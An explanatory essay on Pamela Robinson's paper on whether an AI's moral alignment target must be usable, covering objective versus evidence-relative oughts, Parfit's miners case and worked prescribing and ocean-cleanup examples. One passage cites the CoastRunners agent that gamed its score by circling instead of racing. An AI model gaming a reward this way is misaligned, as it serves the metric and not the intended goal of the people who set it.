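# Pamela Robinson's "Action Guidance and AI Alignment": must an AI's moral standard be one it can use?

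## The paper's question and the ideas behind it

AI alignment is the work of getting artificial intelligence systems to act as a chosen standard requires. The standard might be a user's instructions, people's preferences or a set of moral principles. Suppose designers choose morality and know the correct moral standard. What it requires in a given case may still depend on facts the system cannot know. Should the designers align the system with that standard anyway, or does an AI need a standard it can use?

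The philosopher Pamela Robinson takes up this question in "Action Guidance and AI Alignment", a paper in the proceedings of the 2023 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), pages 387–395. AIES's *The Program Guide* (2023) lists it as a lightning talk in Montréal on 8 August, and *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, cites it.

Robinson is an assistant professor at the University of British Columbia (UBC), Okanagan, with a doctorate from Rutgers University. According to UBC's *Pamela Robinson* page, Robinson works on normative uncertainty, which is doubt about what is right or valuable, and on the ethics and risks of AI. Several papers combine these interests. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, asked how an AI should decide when the people its decision affects disagree about morality. Robinson (2025), in *The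 AI-design regress*, argued that people also disagree about which methods would produce the right decisions, so designers who want to avoid arbitrary choices face a regress.

Before the question of usable standards arose for AI, moral philosophers already disagreed about whether a moral theory must be one that the people it applies to can use. Applying their dispute to AI requires some terms, starting with one for what designers align an AI with.

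### Alignment targets

An alignment target is whatever designers intend to align an AI system with. Baum (2025) describes the boundaries between AI safety, AI alignment and machine ethics as vague, and complains that this leaves researchers without clear guidance on where their work belongs. Discussions of alignment targets, however, have a standard starting point.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, split the alignment problem in two. The technical problem is how to encode values or principles in artificial agents so that the agents reliably do what they ought to do. The normative problem is which values or principles, if any, to encode. *Action Guidance and AI Alignment* concerns the normative problem, which technical work often ignores, according to *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field.

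Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that the two problems can be solved separately, with engineers first building a machine able to take on any values and everyone else choosing the values later. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This resembles moral theories on which the right act is the one that maximises some good. It is much less clear how to use reinforcement learning to build an agent that respects rights, since rights limit what anyone may do to maximise a good. Kantian and contractualist theories are more demanding still, because an agent has to understand what a reason is, and put reasons through a hypothetical test, before it can know how to proceed. Gabriel judged in 2020 that this went well beyond what most existing systems could do. So an agent may be unable to use a standard because it lacks an ability,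 even when it has all the information it needs.

Gabriel then lists six candidate targets, at first for the simple case of one person and one AI:

- Instructions: the AI does what the person tells it to do.
- Expressed intentions: the AI does what the person means it to do.
- Revealed preferences: the AI does what the person's behaviour shows that they prefer.
- Informed preferences: the AI does what the person would want if they were rational and informed.
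- Interest or well-being: the AI does what is objectively best for the person.
- Values: the AI does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this.

Gabriel finds a problem with each of the first five. Instructions can be followed too literally, as when King Midas was granted his wish that everything he touched turn to gold. In the racing game CoastRunners, an agent that had learned to maximise its score circled collecting points and never finished the race. Intentions are a better guide, but people can intend harm, or intend something foolish because they have the facts wrong. Preferences are hard to infer from behaviour, because many different sets of preferences would explain the same behaviour. People also sometimes prefer what hurts them, or have learned to want little because they have had little. Correcting preferences for ignorance and bad reasoning doesn't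 remove malice, since a perfectly informed person can still wish to harm others. Finally, stealing may be in a person's interests, but that doesn't entitle them to steal.

Skorburg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *The alignment problem's problem*, reply that Gabriel dismisses idealized preferences too quickly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) instead proposes replacing preferences with normative standards that all the relevant stakeholders negotiate and agree on.

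The candidates differ in how much an AI must know to act on them. An AI receives instructions in words. Gabriel counts it as an advantage of revealed preferences that they rely on data the agent can access. But what a person would want if fully informed depends on information that the person, and quite possibly the AI, lacks. What is objectively best for someone can depend on facts that nobody knows.

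Gabriel's own proposal is to align AI with principles, but he concedes that in practice designers would have to use some set of *beliefs* about value, since they can't connect a machine to value itself. This helps with ignorance about which principles are right, because designers can find out what a community believes about value without first settling whether the community is right. It doesn't help with ignorance about which actions satisfy a principle. Gabriel states act utilitarianism as the theory that the right action is whichever one *will* produce the greatest happiness for the greatest number of sentient creatures. If a community believed this, the designers would know which principle to use, but neither they nor the machine would know which action satisfies it.

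The same passage in Gabriel shows how easy it is to move from one standard to another. After comparing reinforcement learning with act utilitarianism, Gabriel remarks that some AI researchers include maximising *expected* utility, which weights each possible result by its probability, in their definition of an ideal artificial agent. An action with the highest expected utility can still turn out terribly, so a machine that always maximises expected happiness will sometimes violate act utilitarianism as Gabriel states it.

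### The doctor and the undetectable allergy

For example, suppose a doctor is treating a patient with an infection. Drug A would clear it up in days, and drug B would take three weeks. One person in 10,000 is severely allergic to drug A, and no test can detect the allergy beforehand. The doctor reads the patient's records, asks about past reactions, finds nothing and prescribes drug A, but the patient turns out to have the allergy.

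Whether the doctor did what a doctor should depends on which sense of "should" we use. The objective ought is what an agent should do given all the facts, known or unknown. This patient is allergic, so the doctor objectively ought to have prescribed drug B. The evidence-relative ought is what an agent should do given the evidence the agent has. On the doctor's evidence, drug A was a much better choice than drug B.

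Some invented numbers show how wide. Let a quick recovery be worth 100, a slow one 60 and the severe reaction −1,000. The expected value of drug A is

0.9999 × 100 + 0.0001 × (−1,000) ≈ 99.9

against 60 for drug B. If p is the probability of the allergy, drug A is worth 100 − 1,100p, which drops below 60 only when p passes about 3.6 percent. The doctor's evidence put p at 0.01 percent. (Expected value is just one way to fill in the evidence-relative ought. A more cautious rule could give extra weight to the worst outcome, and it would still be evidence-relative so long as it drew only on what the doctor had to go on.)

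Robinson gives a milder case of the same kind in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, where the agent is an imagined "AI Decider", an all-purpose system that makes decisions affecting people in morally significant ways. Alice and Bob want to see a film together, but Alice believes the cinema is open tonight and Bob believes it is closed. It would be best for them to go if it is open and to stay home if it is closed. An AI Decider that cannot find out for itself might put the probability that it is open at 0.5 and decide that they should stay home, or look into it further. What is in fact best for Alice and Bob depends on whether the cinema is open, but the machine has to decide using the 0.5 probability.

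Robinson's paper covers ignorance about morality itself as well as about descriptive facts such as allergies and opening hours. If designers gave the AI Decider the true moral theory, it would make "the objectively moral choice". But they can only give it the theory they *think* is true, which doesn't guarantee that choice. Alternatively, they could have the machine divide its confidence among several moral views and weigh what is at stake on each. For example, Emma thinks that she and Fred must give their holiday money to charity, while Fred thinks they have no such obligation. A system that assigned the two views equal probability, and treated neglecting a real obligation as far worse than giving needlessly, might recommend that they give.

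Philosophers disagree about whether moral doubt of this kind affects what an agent ought to do, as doubt about an allergy does. Those whom Robinson calls "Excluders" say that only descriptive uncertainty matters. An earlier article by Robinson, which PhilPeople dates to 2021, examines the objection that a person's doubts about the facts can depend on their doubts about morality. The phrase "the evidence available" therefore leaves open whether evidence on moral questions counts.

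The doctor example also illustrates the difference between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness is a statement of what makes an action right, whether or not anyone can apply it when choosing. "The right prescription is the one that will leave this patient best off" is a criterion of rightness. It may be a good one, but the doctor can't use it to choose a prescription, because nothing the doctor can check will reveal which one that is. A decision procedure is a method an agent can carry out to choose an action. The doctor's might be to read the records, ask about allergies, and prescribe the standard drug unless there is a reason not to.

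The distinction between criteria and procedures is different from the one between objective and evidence-relative standards, because a criterion can also be evidence-relative. "The right prescription is the one with the highest expected value on the doctor's evidence" still states what makes a prescription right. The doctor may be unable to apply even this one. With forty possible drugs, six interacting conditions and ten minutes per appointment, no doctor will finish the calculation.

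Computers are faster, but they run out of time too. *Safe AI and moral AI*, an essay on what alignment with morality would take, points out that a procedure which needs "a galaxy's worth of computronium and a billion years" is of little use when a decision is needed soon. (Computronium is hypothetical matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible.) If the true moral algorithm takes too much computation to run, an aligned AI needs an approximation that is accurate and efficient enough for practical purposes. Moral rules may reduce the computation, but applying them can take knowledge the agent lacks. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* lists precise guidance and ease of implementation among the strengths of deontology, the family of theories built on duties and rules. Among the weaknesses, it lists the background knowledge an agent needs to interpret the rules.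 "Do not prescribe a drug to which the patient is allergic" is short, clear and precise, but our doctor had no way of knowing that the prescription would break it.

Philosophers call what is missing here action guidance. A norm has action guidance for an agent when it can lead that agent to a choice using the information and abilities the agent has. The rule about allergies guides the doctor when the allergy is on the chart, but not when it is undetectable. Philosophers disagree about what counts as guidance. *Actual Guidance Is Enough* (Fischer 2023) defends the common assumption that judging an action wrong can guide a person in deciding whether to do it, which Nate Sharadin and Rob van Someren Greve had cast doubt on.

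The remaining distinction is between conforming to a norm and following it. An agent conforms to a norm by doing what it requires, and follows it only if the norm guided that choice. Suppose a careless colleague sees the same allergic patient, misreads a label and hands over drug B by accident. The patient is fine and the colleague has conformed to the objective norm, but the norm didn't guide the choice. Another colleague prescribes drug A because the manufacturer paid for a holiday, and so conforms to the evidence-relative norm without following it. The original doctor, whose patient had the bad reaction, is the only one of the three who followed a norm, because that doctor chose drug A by weighing the evidence.

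Results alone will rarely show which norm, if any, an agent is following. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000 the patient has no allergy, drug A is right on both the objective and the evidence-relative ought, and the bribed doctor's prescriptions look just like the conscientious doctor's. Robinson considers a similar case with a machine, an AI Decider that predicts the result of combining people's moral judgments without really combining them. Its decisions might match those of the genuine process every time, but Robinson notes that one might still object that they would not be "grounded in the right reasons". *Safe AI and moral AI* likewise holds that a machine's moral evaluations must steer what it does as well as be accurate.

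### Why the question has two parts

Suppose an AI system prescribes drug A in the doctor's place, with the same records and the same patient, and the patient has the reaction. Did the system act rightly?

The word "rightly" needs care here, because it is unclear that a prescribing system has duties in the way a doctor does. Robinson assumes only that there are better and worse ways for the AI Decider to decide, and that this matters when we evaluate its designers' choices. The paper does not assume that the AI Decider has moral obligations like ours. People who take the objective ought as their criterion of rightness will say that the system got this case wrong, while those who take the evidence-relative ought will say that it got the case right and the patient was unlucky.

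The two camps may agree completely about what the system should have consulted when it chose. It had only the records, the allergy rate and the recovery times, and someone who thinks drug B was the right prescription can hardly ask a machine to consult an allergy that no test can find. Conversely, two people may share a criterion, such as the highest expected value on the evidence, but disagree about whether the system should attempt the calculation for each patient or follow the clinical guideline.

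"Align the AI with the correct moral standard" can mean two things. It can be about what counts as the AI acting rightly, in which case the standard may depend on facts hidden from the AI. Or it can be about what the AI should consult when it chooses, in which case the AI can't use a standard that depends on undetectable allergies. A hospital might reasonably want both an objective standard, to record every prescription that harmed a patient, including harms nobody could have foreseen, and a usable one, to guide a machine that relies on the patient's chart.

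## Must a moral theory be usable by those it applies to?

A hospital can keep one standard for its records and another for its wards, but a doctor who asks "What ought I to do?" wants a single answer. Philosophers disagree about what settles it. Objectivists say that the objective ought does, and perspectivists say that the evidence-relative ought does. One influential argument for perspectivism starts from action guidance:

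1. A moral theory must be able to guide the actions of the people it applies to.
2. An objective ought cannot guide people who lack the facts it depends on.
3. So what people ought to do depends on their evidence.

In *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance*, Way and Whiting trace this thought back at least to H. A. Prichard. He pointed out that if duty depends on the facts of the situation, we may have duties that we can perform, but never because they are duties. For instance, the allergy doctor could have handed over drug B by accident, but not because of the allergy.

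The two premises only count against the objective ought. The conclusion also requires that an evidence-relative ought can guide people where an objective one can't, which is less obvious than it looks.

### Ten miners and three floodgates

An objectivist could say that the objective ought did guide the allergy doctor. The doctor aimed at the best prescription, judged that it was drug A, and was unlucky. Parfit's unpublished manuscript *What We Together Do* (1988) describes a case where aiming at the best act is itself the mistake. Floodwater is rising around ten trapped miners, who are in either shaft A or shaft B. The two are equally likely on the evidence, and the rescuers must close one of three floodgates before they can find out which shaft the miners are in.

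| | Saved if the men are in shaft A | Saved if the men are in shaft B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close gate 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Close gate 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Close gate 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Gate 1 saves 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 men in expectation, and so does gate 2. Gate 3 saves nine for certain. (In versions with a hundred miners, the rescuers can block one shaft or neither. Blocking a shaft saves 50 in expectation, while blocking neither saves 90.)

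The rescuers ought to close gate 3, even though this is certain to be objectively wrong. Whichever shaft the men are in, closing one of the other gates would save all ten. So when the rescuers close gate 3, they can't be choosing the act most likely to be objectively right.

Somewhat better evidence wouldn't change this. If the probability that the men are in shaft A is p, closing gate 1 saves 10p men in expectation, which is more than nine only when p is above 0.9. Rescuers who are 80 percent sure the men are in shaft A should still close gate 3.

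Donald Regan had published a case with the same payoffs in 1980, about someone who must decide whether to push a button without knowing what another person will do. In Frank Jackson's 1991 version, as Fox (2019) retells it in *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, a doctor must choose among three pills. The doctor knows that pill B will greatly improve a patient's condition without curing it. One of pills A and C is a complete cure and the other is lethal, but the doctor can't tell which is which. Jackson sided with the perspectivists, who hold that the doctor ought to prescribe pill B. In his article, he defended a "decision-theoretic" consequentialism, which judges acts by their expected value rather than their actual results.

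Jackson's doctor case is also a problem for the suggestion that objectivists and perspectivists are just using "ought" in two senses. The doctor may know that in the evidence-relative sense she ought to prescribe pill B, and that in the objective sense she ought not to, but she still has to decide what to do. Fox argues that to finish deliberating she needs to know what she ought to do, full stop, and that splitting this "ought" into two senses just raises the same question again.

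### Was closing gate 3 right, or only sensible?

Parfit concluded that people deciding what to do should aim at what is right given their evidence. But he also wrote that objective rightness has "obvious priority" in a moral theory, as its ideal, even though it has little practical importance. An objectivist can accept nearly all of this and say that the rescuers chose sensibly, although the best act was one they couldn't identify.

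Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, thinks the case supports a stronger conclusion, and begins with how we judge the rescue afterwards. Oedipus killed a man and married a woman, not knowing they were his father and mother. When he learned the truth, he judged that his acts had been wrong all along. Suppose the rescuers, by contrast, close gate 3, lose one man, and then learn that everyone was in shaft A. They will wish they had known, but it's natural for them to go on thinking they did what they ought to have done. If they had gambled on gate 1 and saved all ten, it would be natural to think they had taken an indefensible risk.

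But if hindsight supports the evidence-relative ought in the mine case, it seems to support the objective ought in the case of Oedipus. Andrić acknowledges this tension but doesn't resolve it, so hindsight is a weak basis for choosing between the two oughts in general.

A second argument starts from the premise that people are blameworthy for an act only if they ought not to have done it. Rescuers who saved all ten by a reckless guess would be blameworthy, so they ought not to have saved all ten, at least in that way. Objectivists can reject the premise about blame. Suppose someone slips what they think is poison into a rival's tea, and it turns out to be medicine the rival needed. We blame the would-be poisoner, but an objectivist can say that putting the medicine in the tea was the right thing to do. Andrić replies that anyone who separates blame from wrongdoing in this way owes an explanation.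 That seems fair, though objectivists could begin their explanation with the poisoner case.

The case has also caused trouble in logic. It sounds true that if the men are in shaft A we ought to block shaft A, and that if they are in shaft B we ought to block shaft B. They are in one or the other, so it seems to follow that we ought to block one of the shafts. But we ought to block neither. In 2010 Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane responded by denying that modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from "if P then Q" and P, is valid for ordinary "if" sentences. Andrić offers a less drastic solution, on which the two "if" sentences are true only as claims about what would be *best*, and what is best need not be what we ought to do.

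### Criteria without procedures

Many objectivists would say that the argument from action guidance is mistaken about what a moral theory must do. In defense of act utilitarianism, R. Eugene Bales argued in 1971 that a criterion of rightness need not be a decision procedure. On this view, "Save as many as you can" could be the true criterion even if it is a terrible procedure for the rescuers because it leads them to gamble on a shaft.

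This rejects premise 1. Way and Whiting think that objectivists can keep a version of it, because "able" has two meanings. A tennis player on a plane, with her racket in the hold, is able to serve in the sense that she has the skill, but she isn't able to serve there and then. The allergy doctor has the general ability to avoid a drug because a patient is allergic to it, and would use that ability if the allergy were on the chart, but lacks the specific ability to do so with this patient. Objectivists can agree that a moral theory must appeal to considerations that people have the general ability to act on. The argument for perspectivism needs the stronger claim that whenever people ought to do something, they are able, there and then, to do it for the reasons that make it right.

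Errol Lord defended the demanding claim by arguing that it would be odd if people ought to do something but couldn't do it in a way that earned them any credit. Way and Whiting answer with a case about another doctor. She knows that drug A would cure a dying patient and that drug B would only relieve the pain, but she can't know that something will prevent her from giving drug A. Lord's claim entails that people ought to do only what they can do, so it can't be that she ought to give drug A. Presumably, then, she ought to give drug B. But if she gives drug B while thinking that she could cure the patient, she is being callous and deserves no credit.

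This is a problem for perspectivists in particular. They say that what we ought to do depends on our evidence, but whether we can do something often depends on facts outside our evidence. The same doctor's case is a reason to doubt that evidence-relative theories always guide action, because she can't tell that drug B is the one she ought to give.

The evidence-relative ought can also fail to guide people in more ordinary cases. Parfit defines the subjectively right act by what the agent has *reason* to believe, so unreasonable beliefs can't justify an act. A doctor who misreads a trial report or miscalculates expected value may be unable to tell what she ought to do on her evidence, just as the allergy doctor couldn't tell which drug was objectively right. If a theory had to guide everybody correctly on every occasion, the evidence-relative ought would fail along with the objective one.

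### Fox's weaker premise

Fox defends the argument from action guidance by giving it a much weaker first premise, that it is *sometimes* possible for a moral theory to guide someone correctly. The second premise is that if objectivism is true, this is never possible, even for people who know all the relevant facts. Hardly anybody will dispute the first premise, so the argument's success depends mainly on the second.

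It rests on Fox's account of what following a theory involves. Fox imagines a utilitarian, Jim, who believes that he ought to give to charity but is too weak-willed to do it. A demon tinkers with his brain, and Jim donates. He has conformed to utilitarianism without following it. On Fox's account, people follow a theory only if they reason correctly from it to the act and hold the moral beliefs they reason with for reasons the theory counts as right. Someone who repays a loan because God commands us to keep promises isn't following Kant, even if Kant's theory also requires repayment.

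Next, Fox argues that anyone who is an objectivist about action should also be an objectivist about belief, and hold that we may believe something if and only if it is true. On that view, only the truth of a belief can make it permissible, so evidence can't. The only reason to believe that a promise binds us is then that it does. But nobody can believe something simply because it is true. We believe things because of evidence, testimony, or how they seem to us. So if objectivism is true, nobody ever holds moral beliefs for the right reasons, and nobody ever follows a moral theory. Perspectivism avoids this result because it counts evidence as a right reason for belief.

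This argument is ingenious, but it depends heavily on the step from action to belief. An objectivist could say that the facts determine what a doctor ought to prescribe, while the evidence determines what she ought to believe. Fox replies with the case of a doctor, Jill, whose evidence strongly suggests that pill A is the cure and pill B is lethal, when the reverse is true. On the mixed view, Jill ought to believe that she ought to prescribe pill A, but she ought not to intend to prescribe it. If she met both requirements, she would be irrational. This is a real problem for the mixed view, but an objectivist may find it easier to accept than the conclusion that no one has ever followed a moral theory.

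Whiting, in *Guided by the Truth*, rejects Fox's argument and a related one by Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way. He replies to McHugh and Way partly by arguing that a person can act well on evidence of what makes an act right. If Marcie sees Sherman's symptoms, infers that he needs medicine and gives it to him, she seems to act as she should for good reasons. For an objectivist, Sherman's need makes her act right, and his symptoms are only evidence of that need. If such evidence is good enough for action, objectivists can ask why evidence of a moral truth isn't good enough for moral belief.

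### Smith on error and uncertainty

People who lack the facts may be wrong or unsure. Smith treats these cases separately in *Making Morality Work* (2018), and the distinction matters to much of the dispute. Graham's (2019) review of the book sets out its two notions of usability. People can use a principle in the *core* sense if their beliefs about their options would lead them to derive a prescription from it. The *extended* sense also requires those beliefs to be true.

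Jill can use the objective principle "prescribe the pill that will cure the patient" in the core sense. She believes that pill A will cure the patient, so she derives "prescribe pill A", and the patient dies. The principle guided her, but to the wrong prescription. Premise 2 is therefore false of people who are confidently mistaken, unless "guidance" means correct guidance.

There are three ways to respond to the demand that a moral theory be usable. The Pragmatic Response changes the theory so that people can use it. The Austere Response, which is close to Bales's position, rejects the demand and places the fault with the people, who need better information. The Hybrid Response keeps the theory's criterion of rightness and adds decision guides that people can use.

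Smith chooses the Austere Response to error. According to Graham, the book argues that no plausible theory is usable in the extended sense, however we modify it. It also considers why people want a moral theory to be usable. Some think the concept of morality requires it, and for them core usability may be enough. Others think it unfair if some people can't live a successful moral life, but a theory that excuses honest mistakes makes a blameless life possible for everyone. Still others want a usable theory because it would improve social welfare or produce the best pattern of actions, but neither the Austere Response nor its rivals can guarantee these benefits.

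The rescuers are evenly split between believing that gate 1 would save the most men and believing that gate 2 would. On Smith's definition, core use requires full belief, so they can't derive a prescription from "save the most men". For uncertainty, the book adopts the Hybrid Response, which has a ranking of guides because no single guide will suit every occasion. The top guide has the same content as the criterion. The next is to maximise expected "deontic value", roughly how well an act does by the theory's own standard. Further guides follow, down to one that permits everything. People should use the highest-ranked guide they can. The rescuers can't use the first, but they know the probabilities and the payoffs, so they can use the second, and they close gate 3. People who don't know the probabilities need a lower-ranked guide, and one of Smith's sample guides is "Do what your predecessor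 in office did in similar circumstances."

### Which guide?

All this assumes that people know how the guides rank. Another of Smith's sample guides is to do whatever is most likely to be objectively right. Rescuers who are 80 percent sure of shaft A and use this guide will close gate 1, with a one-in-five chance of losing all ten men. If they maximise expected value instead, they will close gate 3. So a mistake about the ranking could be fatal, and the rescuers may be as unsure about the ranking as they are about the shafts.

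The book's solution is a set of precepts for ranking the guides, then maxims for ranking the precepts, then counsels for ranking the maxims, and so on without end. People get guidance from the first level at which they are no longer uncertain. If they are uncertain at every level, they get none. Smith concedes this but expects such cases to be uncommon. Graham suspects instead that people grow less certain as the questions become more abstract. This seems right to me for most rescuers, who will have firmer views about floodgates than about maxims for ranking precepts.

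*Should You Look Before You Leap*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, discusses a hypothetical adviser, Tim, who gives an uncertain person a rule for handling uncertainty and then learns that the person is unsure about that rule too. Tim could refuse to give another rule on the grounds that he has already answered. But he could have refused to give the first rule on similar grounds, since morality already determines what people should do. It is hard to see why he should help with the first doubt but not the second.

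The regress is a problem mainly for the requirement that there be a usable rule for *every* occasion. A ranking that helps most rescuers is still worth having. But anyone who accepts guidance on only most occasions has given up the strict version of premise 1, and can no longer reject an objective criterion just because it sometimes leaves people without guidance.

Graham would drop the ranking, and questions the definition that made it necessary. Suppose that pressing a button has a 50 percent chance of doing some good and otherwise does nothing. Someone who accepts that we ought to produce the most good, and presses the button for that reason, has surely used the principle without a full belief about what the button will do. If so, uncertainty doesn't make objective principles unusable, and the Austere Response is adequate for uncertainty as well as error.

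But the button is an easy case, because pressing it can't turn out worse than leaving it alone. Each of the rescuers' options might turn out worse than another, and the one they should take is wrong under the objective principle. An objectivist can add that some wrongs are graver than others, and that conscientious people will accept a small one to avoid risking a terrible one. But then the rescuers need to know how great a risk of ten deaths would justify accepting one certain death, and they can't work that out from the principle "save the most men".

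## Robinson's argument, and what changes when the agent is an AI

The rescuers at the mine have the eyesight and knowledge they happen to have, and moral philosophers take those limits as given. With an AI system, designers choose what it can detect, how long it may compute and what they train it to do. They also choose its alignment target, and Robinson offers advice about that choice in *Action Guidance and AI Alignment*. Robinson's first step, as quoted in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, is to look for principles that an AI "possibly could and should be aligned with". Robinson sees no point in trying to align AI agents with principles they can't be aligned with, or that we don't care to align them with.

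The review uses this quotation to argue that choosing the right values is crucial to alignment. It also cites the paper and one other for the observation that people make ethical decisions with incomplete and imperfect information, and adds that AI systems will presumably have to do the same. It reports nothing else of Robinson's argument, so Robinson may not hold any of the possible answers discussed below.

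Whether an AI could be aligned with a principle it can't use depends on whether alignment means conforming to the principle or following it. The prescribing system that always chooses drug A conforms to "give the drug that will leave this patient best off" in 9,999 cases out of 10,000. If that counts as alignment, a principle can be a good target even though the machine can't use it. But if alignment means following the principle, the system can't be aligned with this one, because the patient's hidden allergy can't influence its choice. *Safe AI and moral AI* leans towards the second reading, since it requires moral evaluations to guide what the machine does, though it leaves open whether an aligned AI must always choose the morally best action.

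What an AI could be aligned with also depends on how people build it. No machine can act on an allergy that no test detects, but a hospital can connect its system to records it had left out, or pay for more computing time. When a standard turns out to be unusable, designers can often keep the standard and change the agent before the system is used, an option moral philosophers rarely have. So Robinson's first step, finding out what an AI could be aligned with, can't be purely philosophical, because it depends on what engineers could make the AI do. The review quotes a related warning from Tolmeijer and colleagues, that philosophers who don't consult computer scientists may produce theories too abstract to implement.

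### Fairness and blame

One reason to want a usable morality is that it seems unfair to hold people to a standard they cannot meet. They may try as hard as anyone could and still fail at something that matters to them. But if a prescribing system has no stake in acting well, an impossible standard is not unfair to it.

In the paper on moral disagreement, Robinson discusses a similar argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell holds that, without evidence that machines are self-aware, it makes little sense to build virtuous or rule-following machines if the consequences would be very bad for humanity. He proposes consequentialist machines instead. Russell is choosing between moral theories, not between the objective and the evidence-relative ought, and he already uses the usable version of consequentialism, which judges choices by their *expected* consequences. But his argument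 also suggests that a consideration that matters for people may not matter for a machine with no inner life. Robinson adds that this applies at least if the machine is not self-aware. If some future system did have a stake in acting well, the fairness argument would apply to it too.

Fairness still matters for the people who are responsible for the AI. If a regulator fined a hospital for every allergic reaction, the fines would punish it for harms that nobody could have prevented. Some people will defend the fines because they give hospitals and drug companies a reason to look for a test, but they are then defending the policy's results and conceding that the hospital did nothing wrong.

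When the agent is an AI, we also blame its designers rather than the system. Suppose the designers of the prescribing system entered the published allergy rate of one in 10,000 without checking whether it held for their patients, whose actual rate is 5 percent. On the earlier numbers, drug A is worth 100 − 1,100 × 0.05 = 45 for these patients, which is less than drug B's 60. The system did as well as it could with the rate it had, but it repeatedly gave patients the wrong drug. We would blame the designers, who could have looked up the right figure. The argument from blame therefore supports an evidence-relative standard for designers, based on what they knew or should have found out, but it doesn't settle which standard the system should use.

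### Does a machine need to deliberate?

A doctor who asks what she ought to do needs an answer because she is about to act on it. Some machines act without having to work out what they ought to do. A prescribing system might be a long table, compiled by a committee of doctors, that lists a drug for every combination of symptoms. The committee weighed the evidence, and the software only looks up a row. On Fox's account, following a theory means reasoning correctly from it, so the software follows no theory. It still conforms to the evidence-relative ought, because the committee followed it. In this case, only the designers need a norm they can use.

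However, the table covers only the cases that the committee thought of. The review describes a risk that Eliezer Yudkowsky called "unforeseen instantiation", meaning that people can't anticipate every situation an autonomous agent may end up in. The more unforeseen situations a system meets, the more of the weighing it has to do itself, and the more its designers need a standard that it can apply on its own. The review adds that such a system also has to work out what the facts are. Most of the research it surveyed gave more attention to reasoning about what to do. But an AI that acts on beliefs about value, as Gabriel proposed, has to assess whether an action would realise that value, and to allow for being wrong.

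Another reason usable norms matter more for machines than for people is that a machine usually acts even when its intended standard gives it no guidance. Fischer argues that a verdict guides someone only if it helps to settle the question they are asking, so a verdict that an act is both right and wrong guides nobody. A doctor who reached that verdict would notice that she was stuck and might call a colleague. Most programs will still return an option, such as the first on the list or the one whose score is higher in the sixth decimal place. Some accident of the machine's training or code then determines what it does, and its designers may not find out until they see the results.

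### An AI that clears ocean plastic

The remaining reason for wanting usable norms is that they may lead to better results. This reason carries over fairly easily to machines, because it concerns whoever a choice affects, whatever kind of agent makes it. Whether it favours a usable standard in a given case depends partly on calculating the results.

In an example that is not Robinson's and uses invented numbers, an AI steers a boat that collects plastic from the ocean. It can clear a patch of water immediately, which kills any animals there, or survey the patch first, which avoids the harm but takes time and fuel. One patch in five contains animals, and the AI cannot tell whether a given patch does until it finishes the survey.

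| | No animals (probability 0.8) | Animals present (probability 0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear now | +10 | −60 | −4 |
| Survey first | +6 | +6 | +6 |

The boat objectively ought to clear at once in four patches out of five. Suppose the designers want to align it with this objective standard. After each job, they label the patch with the action that would have been better, and they train the system to predict the label. Since 80 percent of the labels are "clear now" and the system has no data that distinguishes one patch from another, it makes the fewest mistakes by predicting "clear now" every time. A boat that acts on this prediction does the objectively right thing 80 percent of the time, but loses 4 points per patch on average. If it instead cleared at once in 80 percent of patches and surveyed the rest, it would still lose an average of 2 points per patch (0.8 × −4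 + 0.2 × 6). A boat that always surveyed would match only a fifth of the labels, but would gain 6 points per patch.

The same problem arises at many probabilities other than 20 percent. If q is the probability that a patch contains animals, clearing now is worth 10 − 70q, which is more than 6 only when q is below about 5.7 percent. But "clear now" remains the most common label until q reaches 50 percent, so copying the most common label produces the wrong choice between those two figures. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) takes from Russell's work on machines that are uncertain about human values the general point that alignment is a matter of choosing policies under uncertainty, and that accurate prediction isn't enough.

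Facts hidden from the system can still have a place in its training. Suppose the designers record how well each action actually turned out and train the system to choose the action with the best average score. Each score depends on whether animals were in the water, which the system could not have known when it chose. But over many patches, the average for clearing approaches −4 while the average for surveying stays at 6, so the system learns to survey. The labels failed because they recorded only which action was better, not by how much. Under those labels, an unnecessary survey, which wastes 4 points, and a deadly clearing, which loses 66, each count as one wrong answer.

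Training on averages also has problems. There is about an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) that the first ten patches the boat clears will all be free of animals, which would make clearing appear to be worth +10. Correcting that estimate means killing animals, unless the designers can run the trials in a simulation that models the animals accurately. The scores may also be wrong. If the designers forget to count harm to animals, clearing earns +10 every time, and more training only makes the boat more reliably destructive. The review reports the same worry about systems that simply maximise a utility score, along with one researcher's proposal to limit how much impact such systems' actions may have.

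The rule "always survey first" avoids all this. It needs no probabilities, and anyone with the boat's logs can check whether the boat complied. But if the boat moves to waters where only 1 percent of patches contain animals, clearing now would be worth 9.3, so the rule would give up 3.3 points on every patch.

Whether the boat should judge the risk for itself depends on how often it would be wrong and how bad a deadly clearing would be. Suppose half the patches carry a 1 percent risk and half carry a 20 percent risk. A boat that could tell them apart would average 7.65 points, compared with 6 under the rule. If it always recognised the low-risk patches but sometimes mistook a high-risk patch for one of them, each mistake would lose 10 points on average (the difference between −4 and 6). It could therefore misjudge up to a third of the high-risk patches before the rule did better. That is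 a generous margin, but it depends heavily on the figure of −60. If a deadly clearing were worth −600, clearing a patch with a 1 percent risk would be worth only 3.9 points on average, and the rule would be the better choice on every patch.

The designers could also improve the boat. With a sonar that detected every animal instantly, it could clear the empty patches and survey the others. In the original waters, it would then average 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 points per patch, 3.2 more than if it always surveyed. If the sonar costs less than 3.2 points per patch, the designers should fit it, and the boat could then use the principle "do whatever will turn out best".

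### Whose guidance?

So far, "usable" has mostly meant usable by the system. But the designers have to choose a training method and a rule months before the boat sails, and someone has to oversee the boat once it is at sea. The system, the designers and the overseer have different information and make different decisions, so a standard that one of them can use may not help another.

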